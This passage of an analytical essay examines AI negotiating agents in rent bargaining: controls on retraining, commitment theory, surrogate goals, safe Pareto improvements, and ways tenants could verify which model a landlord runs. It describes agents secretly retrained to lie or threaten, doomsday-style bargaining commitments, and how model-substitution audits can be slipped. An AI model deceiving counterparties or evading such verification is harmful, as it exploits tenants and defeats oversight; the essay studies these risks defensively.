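| 10% | 10% | 1% | 48 | 63 | 49.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 45 | 52.5 | 46.9 |
| 50% | 40% | 16% | 42 | 42 | 42 |
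| All | 40% | 16% | 42 | 42 | 42 |

If only 25% can retrain, all of them do, and the share of negotiations that fail drops from 16% to 6.25%. If 50% can, the controls change nothing, because only 40% would override without them. A provider could therefore turn away half of all customers who want a tougher negotiator without changing how many negotiations fail.

The benefits of a limit are also uneven. With a 25% limit, the deployers who can retrain average 52.5, which is more than they would earn if nobody overrode, so they have a reason to support controls on everyone else. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning is somewhat similar, because it shut out new customers first.

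Raising the cost of an override works differently. If overriding costs k units per meeting, it pays only until

p = (20 − k) / 50

With k = 5, deployers override 30% of agents, 9% of meetings fail, and everyone averages 44 after costs. However, the cost has to apply to each negotiation, because a company that pays $60 once to train an agent for thousands of tenancies has a k close to zero.

### Landlords, tenants and prompts

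Agents don't meet at random in rent negotiations, because landlords' agents meet only tenants' agents. If landlords can retrain their agents and tenants can't, every landlord gains by overriding the default. Every negotiation then ends 70–30 in the landlord's favour and none fails, so a regulator who counted only failed negotiations would see no problem. Giving tenants the ability to retrain later wouldn't help them much, because a tenant facing an agent that always insists on 70 gets 30 with a default agent and nothing with an overridden one.

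The figures also assume that a deployer can't get the same result with a prompt. If the instruction "never accept less than 70" works, a limit on retraining doesn't matter. A deployer who can't retrain can still change the prompt, the provider and the model's capability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats these as separate choices that a firm makes when it delegates bargaining, and designs its experiments to measure the effect of each.

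A party can also train a smaller model. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that training for helpful, cooperative dialogue prepares a model poorly for representing one side against another. It uses further training to make a model with only 4 billion parameters negotiate more strategically. Controls that cover only the most capable models would not prevent this.

Finally, the game assumes that overrides are hidden. If one deployer could see that the other had already overridden its agent and couldn't undo the change, it would keep its own default agent and take 30 rather than nothing. Fewer negotiations would fail, but deployers would race to override first.

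### Why a commitment has to be visible

Economists studied this race long before AI agents existed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" leaves the seller only the choice to accept or refuse. If each side knows the worst price the other would accept, the first to make such an offer wins.

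If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale, as happens with two overridden agents in the 100-unit game. Schelling also considers a population in which only members of a certain group are bound by their oaths. Members have the advantage, provided everyone knows who belongs.

Instead of swearing an oath, a party can bargain through an agent. Schelling explains that the agent's instructions strengthen the client's position if they are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see this. For example, a government can hold firm more easily if its negotiators are bound by a law that parliament won't have time to amend than if they are free to settle.

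Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what this means for competing firms. Each firm's owner wants profit, but sets the manager's pay so that the manager maximises

θ = απ + (1 − α)S

where π is the firm's profit, S is its sales revenue and α is the weight on profit. The managers then choose how much to produce, each knowing how the other is paid. A manager whose pay also rewards sales (α below 1) produces more, and the rival's manager, who knows this, produces less.

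Suppose the market price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Fershtman and Judd's equations give the profits in the first three rows of this table. The pay scheme in the last row is the same as in the second but is kept secret from firm 2.

| How the owners pay their managers | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit alone | 400 | 400 |
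| Firm 1 also rewards sales, and firm 2's manager knows | 450 | 225 |
| Both also reward sales, and both managers know | 288 | 288 |
| Firm 1 also rewards sales, and firm 2's manager doesn't know | 344 | 250 |

As with overriding, one owner gains by making its manager more aggressive, but both lose if both do it. The gain depends on the rival knowing about the change. In the last row, firm 2's manager doesn't know and so keeps producing 20 units instead of cutting back to 15. Firm 1's extra output then only pushes down the price, and its owner would have done better to reward profit alone.

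A visible commitment can soften competition. Fershtman and Judd find that when two firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, owners prefer managers who keep prices high, because this encourages the rival to raise its prices too. Both firms benefit at their customers' expense.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether instructions that outsiders can't see can work as a commitment. In the simplest case they can't, because outsiders don't respond to what they can't observe. But Katz also found that terms adopted for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk between owner and agent, may commit the agent as a side effect. Something similar could apply when a landlord with one flat bargains through an AI model. A tenant who knows that retraining the model wouldn't be worth the landlord's effort has some reason to expect the developer's default bargaining behaviour,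 even without proof.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, add that merely hiring an agent can be informative. In their example, the first player divides $6 by offering the second either $1 or $5. If the second refuses, both get nothing. A second player bargaining in person would accept $1. If the second player pays for an agent instead, the first may offer $5, reasoning that nobody would pay for an agent who was going to accept $1 anyway.

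This inference is weak for AI agents in general, because people use them to save time. It is stronger if a tenant learns that the landlord paid to train an agent on the company's best salespeople. Koçkesen and Ok's result also requires that the client find it costly or difficult to renegotiate the agent's contract once bargaining starts. Retraining an open-weight model amounts to renegotiating that contract, and it can cost only a few dollars.

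Katz's result is compatible with the 100-unit game, where hidden overrides help the party using them. They work there because the default agent gives way to anyone who insists on 70, whether or not they could accept less. A warier agent would treat the demand as a possible bluff, so hidden toughness works best against a counterpart whose developer trained it to be accommodating.

### Why surrogate goals need proof

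A surrogate goal has to be visible for a slightly different reason. It protects Bob's business only if Alice believes that his agent cares about burnt money. But Bob would do even better by pretending that it does, because Alice would then make the harmless threat and the agent would ignore it. Alice knows this, so she can't rely on Bob's word. If he can retrain the agent cheaply, she can't rely on an inspection from last week either.

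Bob can make up for Alice's doubts about the surrogate goal by having his agent give in more often to money-burning threats. Suppose his agent gives in to threats against the business 40% of the time, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the surrogate goal is real. For Alice to expect both threats to work equally often, an agent with the goal would have to give in to money-burning threats 50% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With better proof that the goal is real, the agent could give in to them less often.

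In DiGiovanni's example of this adjustment, an agent might treat a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $120 on attacking the business, which gives Alice a reason to risk the harmless threat. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that making the surrogate more attractive to threateners makes them more likely to use it but weakens the agent's bargaining position.

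### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for people who bargain through representatives. Their condition is that, for every party,

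u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

Here Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the changed game that the parties tell their representatives to play, Π is the outcome the representatives reach, and u is the value of that outcome to the party.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army or only its leader, and can demand the desert or hold back. If both send armies and demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If both countries instead tell their representatives to send only leaders, and to treat rival claims by leaders as if they were as bad as war, the representatives should make the same demands as before, because their choices have the same structure. But if both demand the desert, their leaders make rival claims instead of their armies fighting, and each country gets 1.

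The countries need to see each other's instructions, and the instructions have to be binding. Otherwise one country could promise to send only its leader and then send an army. The countries don't need to agree on a fair division or predict who would have won.

This kind of improvement can still backfire if people change their demands in response. In the 100-unit game, suppose deployers arrange for two overridden agents to receive 10 each instead of nothing, perhaps through a cheap arbitration service. With 40% of agents overridden, nobody is worse off, and overridden agents earn 46 on average instead of 42. But the higher payoff leads deployers to override more agents, until half of all agents are overridden and everyone averages 40, less than before the arrangement.

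DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this danger. Under participation independence, an agent makes the demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had expected a real conflict, meets the first condition and fails the second. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition counterparts would insist on.

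Access controls could help. If only 25% of deployers can retrain, the arbitration service can't lead to further overrides. The service then raises average earnings from 46.9 to 47.5 and leaves default agents no worse off.

### Locking in too early

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to. The worry is that earlier AIs, or the people directing them, will accidentally rule out these improvements first.

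In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. If both had included a clause for renegotiating after a failure, they could have kept the same demands and fought for control without setting off the device. An AI that had irrevocably committed to the original threat couldn't add the clause later.

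DiGiovanni also suggests that surrogate goals might work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If Bob fixes his agent's demands first, knowing that any threats will later target money he doesn't care about, he has little reason to keep those demands moderate. Alice may then refuse to accept the surrogate.

From this point of view, retraining has some value because it lets deployers correct a crude bargaining rule, whereas tamper resistance would preserve the developer's mistakes along with its good intentions. Being able to prove how an agent will bargain has a similar drawback. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that AIs that can inspect each other's decision procedures can verify cooperative commitments, but that this also makes aggressive commitments more credible. For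 example, a landlord who could prove that an agent never threatens tenants could use the same technology to prove that it never lowers the rent.

This is another argument for keeping constraints narrow. A lasting, provable refusal to extort people rules out few good deals. But if both sides are provably and lastingly committed to demanding 60% of the gains, they can't reach any deal.

### Checking which model is running

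To rely on a letting agent's disposition, a tenant would need to know which weights produced its messages and whether an adapter, a prompt or other software had changed its behaviour. The tenant would also need evidence of how that combination bargains and some assurance that the landlord won't soon replace it.

**Published weights** make it easier to provide evidence of which model a landlord has. A tenants' association that has tested a downloaded copy can compute its hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single weight. The landlord can then show that a file on its computer has the same hash. But the tenant receives only messages, and a matching hash doesn't prove that this file produced them. The landlord could also change the model's behaviour with a separately stored adapter, which wouldn't change the original file's hash.

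Even paying customers can't be sure that a service runs exactly the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites tests by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. The outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the developer's published weights. A service might be using an older version or a heavily compressed copy to save money. A tenant has even less protection, having no contract with the company running the model.

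Secure hardware could help show that the model file produced the messages. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can produce a signed record of the software loaded into it. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Cai and colleagues evaluated such environments as a way to verify that a service runs the model it claims to run.

For a bargaining agent, the signed record would have to cover the weights, any adapter, the fixed instructions and the program that sends the messages. If it covered only the weights, the landlord could run the approved model and rewrite its replies. The record would also have to leave out secrets such as the lowest acceptable rent. The tenant would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The tenant would also need the results of an audit of the same version, because even a perfect record of which model is running doesn't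 show how that model bargains.

A provider's attestation would be simpler for hosted models. The provider already knows whether a customer is using a fine-tuned version, so it could sign each message to confirm that an unmodified model wrote it. If most landlords supplied these signatures, tenants might become suspicious of those who didn't. A landlord running downloaded weights on its own computers would have no provider to sign its messages.

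The tenant would have to trust a company that the landlord pays, and perhaps a reseller as well. *KBF* (2026) audited 28 services that resell access to models and found that 7 were statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. The problems were concentrated among services selling expensive Claude models. A signature from the original provider would be more useful than a reseller's promise, but it would also have to cover the prompt, since an unmodified model can be given aggressive instructions.

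### Testing an agent from the outside

A tenant can still question the agent without the landlord's cooperation. *KBF* identifies a model by its answers to factual questions near the limit of its knowledge, where different models tend to make different mistakes. In tests on 16 services and eight model families, it detected all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms.

That result concerns replacing one model with another. A letting-agent model retrained on 500 sales transcripts would probably remember the same obscure facts as the original, so it might well pass the test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that models with similar designs or training can behave very similarly, which limits tests that rely only on outputs. Many alternatives need access that hosted services don't provide.

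Substitution can also be occasional, as when a landlord uses the original model for most messages and a tougher one when the conversation turns to money. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how likely each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. It allows for honest differences in settings and counts the replies that remain unusual. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

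The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. At that rate, a tenants' association that tested 1,000 honest landlords could wrongly accuse as many as 69 of them. The method compares the replies with ones generated locally by the claimed model, so the association would need its own copy, which it could get only if the model's weights were open. A partial substitution can't be detected from a single reply, so one tenant's short exchange about rent would provide little evidence.

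Testing the agent's bargaining directly would avoid the problem that a retrained model still knows the same facts. But detecting a modest change takes hundreds of negotiations, and the landlord could change the agent after the test. A tenants' association could instead pool its members' real conversations with the agent. These would show how it treats tenants when money is at stake, but only after some members had signed.

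### Reputation and promises about conduct

Pooled conversations could also give landlords a reputation to protect. Fershtman and Judd expect managers who compete repeatedly to learn each other's incentives eventually, even if nobody announces them. A tenant may negotiate with a given landlord only once, but other tenants can share how their own negotiations with that landlord went.

Schelling warns that reputation works as a commitment only when bargaining is public enough for others to learn both the initial position and the outcome. A landlord who makes tenants keep their negotiations confidential prevents this. Reputation can also encourage hard bargaining. A company with thousands of tenancies may refuse one reasonable discount because other tenants would hear about it and ask for the same.

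The developer's reputation gives tenants less to rely on. If people come to expect that agents built on a certain model don't lie, a landlord who secretly retrains an agent to lie can exploit that trust, while the developer and its other customers bear much of the damage.

A landlord can instead promise what the agent will do, without proving anything about its weights. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by observing what happened. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that courts or the loss of reputation could enforce such promises, whereas proving that a representative has adopted different goals seems to require much more insight into how it makes decisions.

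For example, the property company could agree to pay a tenant €5,000 if its agent threatens to contact the tenant's employer. The tenant keeps the messages as evidence. The company owes the money even if it has retrained the agent, changed the prompt or moved to another model, so it also has a reason to check for accidental drift.

This works well for threats, because the person threatened always sees them. It works less well for lies, since a tenant usually can't find out whether another couple offered €50 more, though a court might order the company to produce the records. It works worst for toughness, unless the company promises something measurable, such as a maximum rent increase. The tenant could then rely on the figure in the contract, however tough the agent was.
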